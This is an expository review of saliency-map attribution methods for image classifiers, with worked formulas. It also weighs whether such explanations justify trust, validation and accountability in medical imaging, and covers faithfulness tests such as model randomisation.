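# Whether saliency explanations validate deep image-analysis models and build justified trust in them

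## What is a saliency map, and how is it made?

A saliency map is an overlay on an image that scores each part of the image by its importance to a model's output. Software usually draws the high scores in red or yellow on top of the photograph or scan, which is why many people call the result a heatmap. The procedure that computes the scores is an attribution method. Nearly all attribution methods give post-hoc explanations: somebody trains the model first, and computes the explanation for the finished model afterwards. (Vision scientists also use the phrase "saliency map" for a prediction of where human eyes will land on a picture. That is a different thing.)

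This report covers classification models, which give a whole image one or more labels, such as "gazelle" or "pneumonia", and segmentation models, which label every pixel to outline objects or organs. The formulas below are for classifiers and need to be adapted for segmentation.

### The models underneath

A convolutional network passes an image through a series of layers. In each layer, small filters slide across the output of the previous layer, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are large wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The network then sets negative numbers to zero, an operation called ReLU, and often shrinks the grids by keeping only the largest number in each small neighbourhood. The last layers combine the results into one score per class, and a step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The network learns its filters during training,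 which adjusts them to make its labels more accurate. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained an eight-layer network on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes and examined which patterns activated its filters. Filters in the second layer responded to corners and edges, those in the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and those in the fifth to whole objects.

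A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches (a 224-by-224-pixel image gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels), turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and adds a "class token" that belongs to no patch. In every layer, each token takes in information from all the others, in proportions called attention weights, which the network computes afresh for each image. After the last layer, the network computes the scores from the class token.

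People call both kinds of network black boxes, meaning that a person can observe the output but cannot follow how the network reached it. The term can mislead, since anyone who has the file can print every number in it, but a person cannot tell from those numbers why a particular scan got a particular label. A simple model doesn't have this problem. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Explaining a deep network requires a simpler stand-in, such as a saliency map.

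### Gradients: which pixels would move the score?

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a case where the answer is obvious. Suppose the score for class $c$ were a plain weighted sum of the pixels,

$$S_c(x) = w_c^{T}x + b_c .$$

Then the size of each weight would tell you how much its pixel matters. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum, but close to any given image $x_0$ a weighted sum approximates it (this is a first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score:

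$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}.$$

Backpropagation, the algorithm used in training, computes the derivatives for every pixel in a single backward pass. A colour pixel has three values and so three derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value of the three.

The resulting number measures how much the score would change if the pixel changed by a tiny amount, not how much the pixel contributed to the score. Without the sign, the map also does not distinguish pixels that support the class from pixels that contradict it. Bhati, Neha and Amiruzzaman (2024) note this limitation for medical images in *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques*. One reason to drop the sign is that the same object can produce either one. For example, a dark ball on a bright background has a negative gradient, and a white ball on a dark background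 has a positive one.

Raw gradient maps are also speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, traced how the derivative for one pixel changed as they moved from an image to a second image that no human could tell from the first. It fluctuated sharply, although the network classified every image along the way correctly. Their remedy is to make $n$ noisy copies of the image, compute a gradient map $M_c$ for each, and average:

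$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x+\varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the image's brightness range produced maps that looked more coherent to the researchers, who had no ground truth to compare them with. Using more than about 50 copies changed little. The researchers conceded that scattered pixels might really be central to how the network decides. If so, averaging improves the map's appearance but makes it less accurate.

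### Integrated Gradients and the baseline

Gradients have a second weakness, saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a network of one input,

$$f(x) = 1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x),$$

which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x=2$ the output is 1 and the gradient is 0. The input is the only thing that could have produced the output, and the gradient map gives it no credit at all.

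Integrated Gradients, their fix, compares the image $x$ with a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal, usually a black image. The method walks in a straight line from one to the other and collects the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In the toy network, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the walk and 0 over the second half, so the integral is ½. The distance is 2, so the input receives a score of 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole output. The scores always add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the scores still add up to this difference.

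The baseline limits which pixels the map can highlight. The factor $(x_i - x_i')$ is zero wherever the image matches the baseline, so a map made with a black baseline can never highlight a black pixel. Smilkov and colleagues point out that such a map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier correctly recognises the ball.

Sundararajan and colleagues defended their formula by arguing that it alone satisfied certain reasonable axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others had found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they supply four sets of axioms under which the method is unique within a class of methods. These results strengthen the mathematical argument, but a user still has to choose the baseline.

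### Grad-CAM, with an example by hand

The methods described so far score single pixels. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) scores larger regions, using the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose that layer as the best compromise because its filters respond to things like object parts and its feature maps still contain information about position, which is lost in later layers.

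The recipe has three steps. First, take the score $y^c$ for the class, before softmax, and compute its gradient with respect to every cell of every feature map $A^k$. Second, average those gradients over the $Z$ cells of each feature map to get one weight per map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} .$$

Third, add up the feature maps with these weights and set whatever is negative to zero:

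$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

Suppose the layer has only two feature maps, each two cells by two:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first filter responds at the top left and the second, twice as strongly, at the bottom right. Let the weights be 0.5 and −0.25, so that more of the first pattern raises the score for the class and more of the second lowers it. The weighted sum is

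$$0.5\,A^1-0.25\,A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&-0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

and after the negative values go to zero,

$$L^c=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The viewer sees one warm patch, at the top left. Before the last step, the bottom right counted against the class as heavily as the top left counted for it. The last step removed that evidence, so the bottom-right cell now looks the same as the two cells that counted neither for nor against the class.

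Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values because they reasoned that those regions probably belong to other objects, and because maps that kept them were worse at locating the object in question. To recover the dropped regions, they flipped the sign of the gradients and repeated the calculation. They called the result a counterfactual explanation. In the example, the weights become −0.5 and 0.25, and the map shows 0.5 at the bottom right and nothing elsewhere.

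*What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) reports that, ten years on, most methods of this family still discard negative scores. The paper's own method for transformers, BiCAM, keeps both positive and negative scores. On a photograph with an elephant and a zebra, a query for "tusker" gives positive scores on the elephant and negative ones on the zebra, and a query for "zebra" swaps them. The negative regions match the other objects only roughly, with an overlap (shared area divided by combined area) of 0.26 on one standard collection of photographs and 0.11 on another. A negative score means that slightly strengthening the feature would lower the class score, but removing the zebra from the picture would not necessarily raise it.

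The averaging in the second step also discards differences between the cells' gradients. Suppose the gradients for $A^1$ are −1 at the top left and +1 in the other three cells. Their average is still 0.5, so Grad-CAM still marks the top left as support for the class, even though the gradient there, the only place where the filter responded, is negative. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, explains that a later variant, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient instead of the average. In this example, HiResCAM would give −1 in the top-left cell.

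These maps have low resolution. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last grid was 14 by 14 cells. Software stretches the grid to the size of the image, which gives the maps their familiar soft, round edges.

### Covering parts of the image

Methods that use gradients or feature maps require access to the inside of the network. A second group of methods needs only inputs and outputs. They work by hiding part of the image and checking how the output changes, which is easier to explain to a layperson.

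To make an occlusion map, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In their best-known example, a Pomeranian with a ball, the top label stays "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square. When the square covers the dog's face, the probability drops sharply and the top label becomes "tennis ball". The method requires one run of the network for every position.

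Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, replaced the single square with thousands of random masks. For each image the program

- draws a small grid of random zeros and ones,
- enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image and shifts it by a random amount,
- multiplies the image by this mask $M_i$, which darkens some regions and leaves others visible, and
- records the model's score $s_i$ for the result.

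The importance of a pixel $\lambda$ is then the average score of the masked images, weighted by how visible the pixel was in each:

$$S(\lambda)\approx\frac{s_1M_1(\lambda)+s_2M_2(\lambda)+\dots+s_NM_N(\lambda)}{N\,\bar M},$$

where $N$ is the number of masks and $\bar M$ is how visible a pixel is on average.

The masks are coarse because masking pixels independently would allow an astronomical number of masks and can also distort the network's output, as adversarial noise does. Petsiuk and colleagues tried the method on a photograph of several sheep in which a well-known classifier also reported a cow. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

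LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is a little older. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar colour, and switch random subsets of them to grey. They run the classifier $f$ on each altered image $z$ and then fit a simple linear model $g$ to the results. Its inputs $z'$ are just ones and zeros for superpixels present or absent, and its errors count for more when the altered image is close to the original:

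$$\mathcal L=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2 .$$

Here $\pi_x$ measures closeness. The weight that $g$ gives a superpixel is its importance, and the viewer sees perhaps the ten superpixels with the highest weights. But if the network $f$ is strongly non-linear even near this one image, no linear model $g$ will approximate it well, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge.

SHAP, by Lundberg and Lee, borrows from game theory a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. Imagine revealing the parts of the image one at a time and noting how much the output changes when part $i$ appears. The change depends on which parts are already visible, so one averages over all possible orders. With $F$ for the set of parts and $S$ for those already visible,

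$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big].$$

Computing Shapley values exactly is infeasible for an image because the number of subsets doubles with each additional part, so programs estimate the values from a sample of subsets. Kernel SHAP, one such estimator, is LIME with a particular choice of weights. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions together: the scores add up to the output, absent parts score zero, and a part's score never falls when the model changes to depend on it more.

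*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical taxonomy, stresses that this theorem holds only once somebody has defined the model's output when parts of the input are missing. A photograph has no "missing" value, so one can put in grey, black, or the average of the neighbouring pixels, and each gives a different map. Some of the resulting pictures look unlike anything in the network's training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspected in 2017 that this could produce artefacts.

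They also gave a small example in which two well-founded methods disagree. A model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, and the baseline for both inputs is zero. If the inputs are 1 and 3, the output is 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the straight path from the baseline. The game-theoretic rule gives each input half the credit, because the output is zero if either input is at its baseline. Both answers are defensible and nothing about the model favors either, so two maps of the same image can differ without either being wrong.

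### Attention maps for transformers

In a vision transformer there is a tempting shortcut. The network already computes how much the class token draws on each patch, so why not display that? Last-layer attention does exactly this. Attention rollout goes further and combines all the layers. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, give the rule as

$$R_L=\tfrac12\,(A_L+I)\,R_{L-1},\qquad R_0=I,$$

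where $A_L$ is the matrix of attention weights in layer $L$, and the identity matrix $I$ stands for the skip connection, the path by which a token passes through the layer unchanged. The row of the final matrix that belongs to the class token, laid out as a grid, is the map.

The rollout formula has no term for the class, so it produces the same map for a photograph whether the class of interest is the dog or the cat in it. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticizes many computer-vision methods for this problem and proposes one that traces relevance backwards from the output for a chosen class. Other variants weight the attention by the gradients of the class score. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) correctly adds that rollout ignores the network's non-linear steps, but its claim that rollout also ignores skip connections is too strong. The identity matrix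 in the formula represents those connections, although the equal weight it gives them and attention is a fixed assumption, not a measurement from the network. Before vision transformers existed, Sundararajan and colleagues had warned that attention is only one of several routes by which an input influences an output, so a map of attention alone is incomplete.

One can also apply Grad-CAM to a transformer by arranging the patch tokens as a grid and treating them as feature maps, but results vary considerably. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tested whether highlighted regions mattered to the output of a small transformer for factory inspection. Grad-CAM did no better than a random map, while rollout did far better. On a second dataset the order changed, and RISE beat the attention maps. Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 attribution methods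 on eight network designs and found that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers. Most of the evidence about attribution methods comes from convolutional networks, so findings in the older literature may not hold for transformers.

### Where, but not what

Even a perfect map would only mark a region, without showing how the model interpreted it. Selvaraju and colleagues observe that when Grad-CAM highlights a cat under the label "tiger cat", the coarse map leaves it unclear why the network chose that kind of cat. A sharper version, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by a pixel-level gradient map, picks out the stripes and the pointed ears. That helps, but the viewer still has to infer that the network chose the label because of the stripes, since the same pixels carry colour, texture and shape, and the map does not separate them.

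A saliency map cannot show a reason that has no specific location in the image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The sepia covers the whole image, so no selection of superpixels can express it. A map also cannot show how a model combines features. If a model needs two signs together, the map can mark both, but it looks the same as the map of a model for which either sign is enough. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged this limit in their own method and did not claim that it reveals interactions between inputs or the network's logic.

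A Grad-CAM map can also fail to show how strongly the model favours a class. Selvaraju and colleagues added imperceptible noise to a photograph of a dog and a cat until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99 per cent and "boxer", the dog's breed, a probability of about $10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. The researchers took this as a sign of robustness, but one could equally take it as a warning, because a viewer who saw only that map would not know that the network gave "boxer" almost no probability.

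### Faithfulness and plausibility

Saliency maps can be judged on faithfulness and plausibility, which are easily confused. Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model's output depends on, while plausibility is how right the map looks to a person, regardless of what the model did.

A saliency map can be faithful to the model but implausible to a person. Petsiuk and colleagues imagine a classifier that labels a photograph "car" partly because of the road. A map that highlights the road accurately reflects what the classifier used, but it will score lower when graded against an outline of the car.

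Some methods multiply the gradient map by the image as a last step, which makes the result crisper. But Smilkov and colleagues noticed that a sharp black-and-white edge in the photograph can then appear in the final map even if the gradient map had no edge there. The viewer is reassured by seeing the outline of a familiar object, even though the outline came from the photograph.

Researchers therefore measure plausibility and faithfulness separately. To measure plausibility, they might compare the map with human gaze, as *There is More to Attention* (2025) does, or with regions that experts have drawn. To measure faithfulness, they have to change the model or its input and observe the effect on the output. The two measurements can favour different maps of the same model. For a network that outlines foot ulcers, *TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025) reports that Grad-CAM gives sharper overlays that fit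 the wound better, while attention rollout represents the network's internal computation more faithfully. A clinician shown both would presumably prefer the Grad-CAM overlay.

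## Why ask an accurate image model for an explanation?

*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, gives the example of a pathology report consisting only of "Malignant, confidence: 94%". Few surgeons would want to operate on that alone. A classifier's output looks much the same, but if the 94 per cent is correct, it is not obvious what is missing. The reasons people give for also wanting an explanation are trust, scientific validation and accountability. Each calls for a somewhat different kind of explanation, and each depends on at least one premise that can be settled only with data.

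### Trust

1. A doctor should act on a model's output only with good reason to think it right for this patient.
2. Average accuracy is not reason enough, because it does not tell the doctor which patients the model gets wrong.
3. A doctor who sees the grounds for an output can tell right outputs from wrong ones better than a doctor who sees only the output. (Empirical.)

The conclusion is that doctors should see the grounds before they rely on the model.

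*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) takes two versions of this worry from Maya Krishnan. In the first, a clinician who cannot follow the model's reasoning has no justification for accepting its output. In the second, a clinician who disagrees with the model has no rational way to settle the disagreement. The second version seems stronger. Doctors accept blood tests with known error rates, so accuracy provides some justification, but it helps much less in settling a disagreement.

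Suppose a radiologist working without AI gets 900 of 1,000 scans right, and a model alone gets 940 right. Each scan has two possible labels, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 148 scans, of which the model is right on 94 and the radiologist on 54. A radiologist who always defers to the model gets 940 scans right. One who settles the disagreements by tossing a coin gets 920 on average, which is better than no AI but worse than the model alone. With an explanation that always showed who was right, the total would be 994. In this example, an explanation improves on following the model every time only if it leads the radiologist to the right answer in more than 94 of the 148 disagreements.

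*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* lists calibrated trust among the benefits of explanations. But *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* (2026) says explanations may raise trust, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how clinicians see and interpret them. The argument that explanations build justified trust requires them to raise trust in right outputs and lower it in wrong ones.

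### Scientific validation

1. Researchers usually take their test images from the same collection as their training images. (Empirical.)
2. If a cue goes with the disease only because of how somebody put the collection together, it will go with the disease in the test images too.
3. A model that uses the cue can therefore score as well as a model that uses signs of the disease.
4. Networks do learn such cues. (Empirical.)
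5. Examining the grounds for a model's outputs exposes the cue. (Empirical.)

The conclusion is that a good test score needs a check on the grounds.

Suppose a hospital has 500 chest X-rays with pneumonia and 500 without. Staff took 450 of the pneumonia images with a portable machine, because those patients were too ill to move, but only 50 of the others. A model that uses only the word "portable" in the corner of the image would classify 900 correctly, or 90 per cent. At a second hospital, where staff use the portable machine for half the patients in each group, it would get 50 per cent right, the same as guessing. Rudin (2018) recounts in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that Zech and colleagues found a real network picking up on the word "portable".

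The first premise has good support. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Fahad, Sadib and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies from 2020 to 2025. Several reported accuracies above 90 per cent, including one of 99.8 per cent, but mostly on internal splits or public benchmark images. The reviewers rated 18 of the 24 studies as high concern overall, even though they had included only studies with at least one feature of "responsible" AI, most often a heatmap. Most of the heatmaps had never been evaluated by a radiologist or other expert.

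The last premise is the one that matters for saliency maps, and both supporters and critics tend to assume it. Rudin, a severe critic of post-hoc explanations, nevertheless wrote that even an explained black box would have revealed the "portable" problem, which is a prediction about what people notice when they look at explanations.

### Accountability

1. People harmed by an error must be able to contest it, and somebody must answer for it.
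2. Nobody can do either without knowing what led to the output.
3. The explanation shows what led to the output. (Empirical.)

The conclusion is that a model needs an explanation before anyone uses it on people.

The first premise is moral, and some laws also impose duties to explain. The second premise is too strong, because a patient can contest a wrong diagnosis with a biopsy without knowing why the model failed, and a hospital can accept responsibility on the same basis. It is more convincing when no later test can show that a decision was wrong. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical system that predicts kidney damage to decide who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines. A patient who is refused will want to dispute the reasons, because they determine whether the refusal is fair. Babic and colleagues would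 require an interpretable model here, even a less accurate one, with the rules fixed in advance.

It also matters whether a person makes the final decision. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

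On the third premise, Babic and colleagues think post-hoc explanations can obstruct an inquiry into a mistake. The explanation only approximates the function that produced the error, and a modern system may chain several black boxes, so an investigator has to combine several partial explanations.

### Is accuracy enough?

Opponents of a general duty to explain models argue that medicine should care more about whether something works than about why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and the mechanism of lithium, a mood stabiliser, remains uncertain. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a plausible theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. If a hospital turns down the more accurate of two models because nobody can explain it,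 some patients will go undiagnosed. These critics would rather developers test a model on varied data, compare it with current care in prospective trials, restrict it to the uses they have tested, and keep auditing it.

Such testing can reveal faults without a saliency map or any other account of what the model is using. Fahad and colleagues describe work by Benčević and colleagues (2024) on a segmentation model that outlines skin lesions. The model performed worse on dark skin, where its score for overlap with the reference outlines was 0.744, compared with 0.904 on light skin.

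Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that a hospital can demand both a thorough evaluation and an explanation. Trials are slow and expensive, they often enrol unrepresentative patients, and their results go out of date. An explanation might expose an implausible model before anybody pays for a trial. Cinà and colleagues also reject the comparison between AI and drugs. They think AI is more like an X-ray machine, which only specialists may operate because the operator has to understand how it can fail. AI can become less reliable when its input changes, and hospitals can adopt it very quickly.

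I would rest this reply mainly on the cost and coverage of trials. If a model may fail on a new scanner, that is a reason to test it on that scanner. It is a reason to explain the model only if the explanation gives a warning that testing would miss or give too late. But the opposing view also depends on the empirical premise that somebody runs the trials. Babic and colleagues, who want more trials, noted in 2021 that most AI devices had reached the American market by a route that requires substantial equivalence to an existing device and usually no clinical trial. Five years later, Fahad and colleagues still found mostly retrospective studies in their sample.

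Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make a narrower objection in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. As Cinà and colleagues report it, explanations can be useful in aggregate, for instance to someone auditing a model, but not for a decision about one patient. The user often cannot judge whether the explanation of a single case is sensible and falls back on intuition. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore ask for rigorous validation instead.

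In their answer, Cinà and colleagues concede most of this for images. In a health record, an input such as glucose has a clear meaning, so a doctor can ask whether it should have mattered, but a pixel has no meaning by itself. If a map highlights a kidney, the doctor recognises the kidney but cannot tell whether the model responded to it or to something else in the same place. Their defence of explainable AI is therefore weakest for saliency maps.

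### Explanation or rationalisation?

Babic and colleagues describe a post-hoc explanation as a second, simpler function fitted to the outputs of the black box. The black box still makes the decision, and the simpler function may reach similar outputs in a different way. A user who mistakes it for the real reasoning gets what they call "ersatz understanding", and may become more confident without knowing any more about the model. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it, while any other explanation is wrong somewhere, and the user doesn't know where.

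This description fits LIME well, but gradient maps less well. The derivative of a class score is an exact property of the network, not an approximation. A viewer can still form a false belief from a correct map by taking it to show why the model chose the label, when it only shows how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the score.

Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations do not reproduce a model's reasoning, but argue that they can still be useful. Human experts also give reasons that differ from how they reached a judgement, and scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. They judge an explanation by whether it helps a user to predict how the output would change with the input, or to decide when to overrule the model. They cite a study by Senoner and colleagues (2024), in which radiologists' accuracy in identifying lung lesions was 4.7 percentage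 points higher with AI and saliency maps than with the same kind of AI alone.

The comparison with human experts is a weak argument, because unreliable human explanations are no evidence that saliency maps are reliable. The practical standard is a stronger argument, because it turns the question of whether these explanations are genuine into one that an experiment can answer. One positive experiment is enough to refute the claim that maps can never help, but not to show that they usually do.

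### Models that are interpretable by design

Rudin would avoid the problem by building an interpretable model instead of a black box. People in the field can follow such a model, which might be a short list of rules, and the calculation itself is the explanation. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, and gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted reoffending about as well on data from one Florida county. Rudin proposes that regulators forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists, or at least require developers of black boxes to report how well interpretable models perform.

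But unlike pixels, age and past offences have meaning before a model processes them. Rudin makes a weaker claim about images, that developers can build some forms of interpretability into a vision model without losing accuracy. Babic and colleagues thought that strictly requiring interpretability would mean giving up deep learning altogether.

A current example falls between these positions. Berens (2025), in *Soft-CAM*, written with Kerol Djoumessi, changes only the end of a convolutional network. An ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used design, averages each of its last feature maps $A^k$ to one number and takes a weighted sum of the averages to get the class score. Soft-CAM takes the weighted sum first, separately in every cell, which gives an evidence map for each class $c$:

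$$E^c_{ij}=\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}.$$

It then averages the $Z$ cells of this map to get the score:

$$s_c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}E^c_{ij}.$$

If the evidence map for pneumonia has four cells with the values 4, −1, 0 and 1, the score is their average, 1, and a viewer can see which cells raised it and which lowered it. The score is calculated from the map, so at this level the map necessarily shows how the score was produced.

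For ResNet-50, the new order does not change the result, because a weighted sum of averages equals the average of the weighted sums. Grad-CAM on the last layer of such a network also gives the same map, up to a constant factor and without the negative cells, so "post-hoc" and "by design" explanations differ little here. The change matters more for VGG-16, an older network with several layers after the feature maps. The new order also lets developers shape the map during training, for example with a penalty that pushes most cells towards zero.

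Accuracy, in per cent, hardly moved:

| Network and images | Ordinary | Soft-CAM | Soft-CAM with sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, retinal photographs | 90.7 | 91.5 | 91.1 |
| VGG-16, retinal OCT scans | 99.4 | 99.4 | 98.8 |
| VGG-16, chest X-rays | 95.2 | 95.7 | 95.3 |
| ResNet-50, retinal photographs | 89.9 | 89.9 | 89.5 |
| ResNet-50, retinal OCT scans | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.6 |
| ResNet-50, chest X-rays | 95.3 | 94.2 | 94.1 |

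Optical coherence tomography (OCT) shows the retina in cross-section. The largest loss, 1.2 points, is about 27 more errors in roughly 2,200 chest X-rays. These test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the validation argument applies to this table too.

Soft-CAM makes only the network's last step readable. Its evidence map is about as coarse as a Grad-CAM map, and the layers that produce the feature maps are as opaque as before, so a doctor still cannot see what the network detected in a region.

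### Why a saliency map may not be the explanation needed

Even if all three arguments succeed and a model does need some explanation, a saliency map may not be enough. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky with two attention maps, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and the maps are nearly identical. They therefore explain the wrong label as well as they explain the right one. Some methods separate the classes better, but developers often show only the map for the correct label, so viewers can't check whether the maps for other labels look different.

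The philosopher Emily Sullivan suggests that saliency maps help establish whether a model is suitable for its task. *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* disputes this because a gradient map describes the model only around one image, whereas suitability depends on how the model behaves across many. Many maps together might reveal a pattern, but using them for validation would still require someone to decide which images to include and what counts as a pattern.

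Other kinds of information may serve the same purposes better. An uncertainty estimate could help a doctor decide which outputs to double-check, and accuracy figures for each hospital and patient group are directly relevant to validation. For accountability, the "institutional explanations" that Hatherley and colleagues also recommend may matter more than any picture. These cover who built the system, what choices they made and how they tried to avoid bias.

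### What experiments would have to show

The case for saliency maps therefore depends on claims that researchers can test:

- **Trust:** People who use AI with a map make fewer errors than people who use the same AI without one, because they overrule more of its wrong outputs without overruling as many more of its right ones. They should also do better than the AI alone, or there is little reason to involve them. Higher ratings of trust would not support the argument.
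- **Scientific validation:** Given two models with equal test accuracy, people who see the maps can pick out the one that relies on a shortcut, without knowing beforehand what the shortcut is. The model they reject then loses more accuracy at a new hospital.
- **Accountability:** Investigators who have the map find the cause of a known error more often than investigators who do not, and different investigators reach the same answer.

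The validation and accountability claims also require the maps to be faithful, which researchers can check without asking any user at all.

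## Does a saliency map show what the model used?

Researchers have no known answer to check a saliency map against. If they already knew which pixels a network's output depends on, they would not need the map. So they either alter the model and check whether the map changes too, or remove the pixels that the map ranks highest and check whether the model's output falls. Both tests are simple in concept but have been surprisingly hard to put into practice.

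### Randomising the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two ways of altering the model. In the weight test, the researcher makes a map for a trained network, replaces the network's weights with random numbers, and makes a new map for the same image. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights in stages, from the layer nearest the output down, until nothing the network had learned was left. For a plain weighted sum, the gradient map consists of the weights themselves, so new weights give a new map. A map that reflects what a deep network has learned should also change a great deal when the weights are replaced.

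In the label test, the researcher shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a second network on them. Because the labels now have nothing to do with the images, the network can only memorise them. Adebayo and colleagues trained the network until its answers matched the shuffled labels for more than 95 per cent of the training images, and on new images it did no better than guessing. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the maps could not have been explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

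Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backprop failed. It computes gradients in the usual way, except that it sets negative values to zero each time it passes back through a ReLU. Its maps hardly changed under the weight test, even when every weight in the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, the sharper version that picked out the tiger cat's stripes, gets its fine detail from a Guided Backprop map, and it failed too. The Guided Backprop maps did change under the label test, but they still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and a viewer could easily have accepted them.

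In the Integrated Gradients map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of the network. The maps from before and after randomisation ranked the pixels similarly when the signs of the scores were ignored, but with the signs kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. One factor in the method's formula, the difference between image and baseline, does not depend on the network's weights, which helps to explain these results.

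Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing maps with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model, and the two looked strikingly alike. They traced the resemblance to the convolutional design, using a network with a single three-by-three filter. In that network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the filter's nine positions around the pixel are active. Across a patch of plain sky, the pattern of active positions is constant, so the gradient is too. At the edge of a wing, the pattern changes and a line appears in the map. This also happens with a random filter, so a crisp outline of a bird is not evidence that the network has learned anything about birds.

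### The dispute over the sanity checks

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the tasks could have caused some of these failures. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A trained network uses the digit, and an untrained one may also respond mainly to it. Correct maps for the two networks would then look alike, and their similarity would not be evidence against the method.

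They therefore built tasks in which the correct maps had to differ. In one, they added a shape to some of the digits and trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the shape. In another, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and based the label on the espresso alone. Guided Backprop now passed the check, because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both halves for a random one. Plain gradients did the same, so on these tasks the check gave no reason to prefer either method.

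*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) therefore treats a failure as a fact about a particular combination of method, network and task. On this view, a failure doesn't show that Guided Backprop never depends on the model. But a developer whose own maps fail still cannot tell a trained network from a random one by looking at them, whether the method is insensitive to the model or the correct maps for the two networks happen to coincide.

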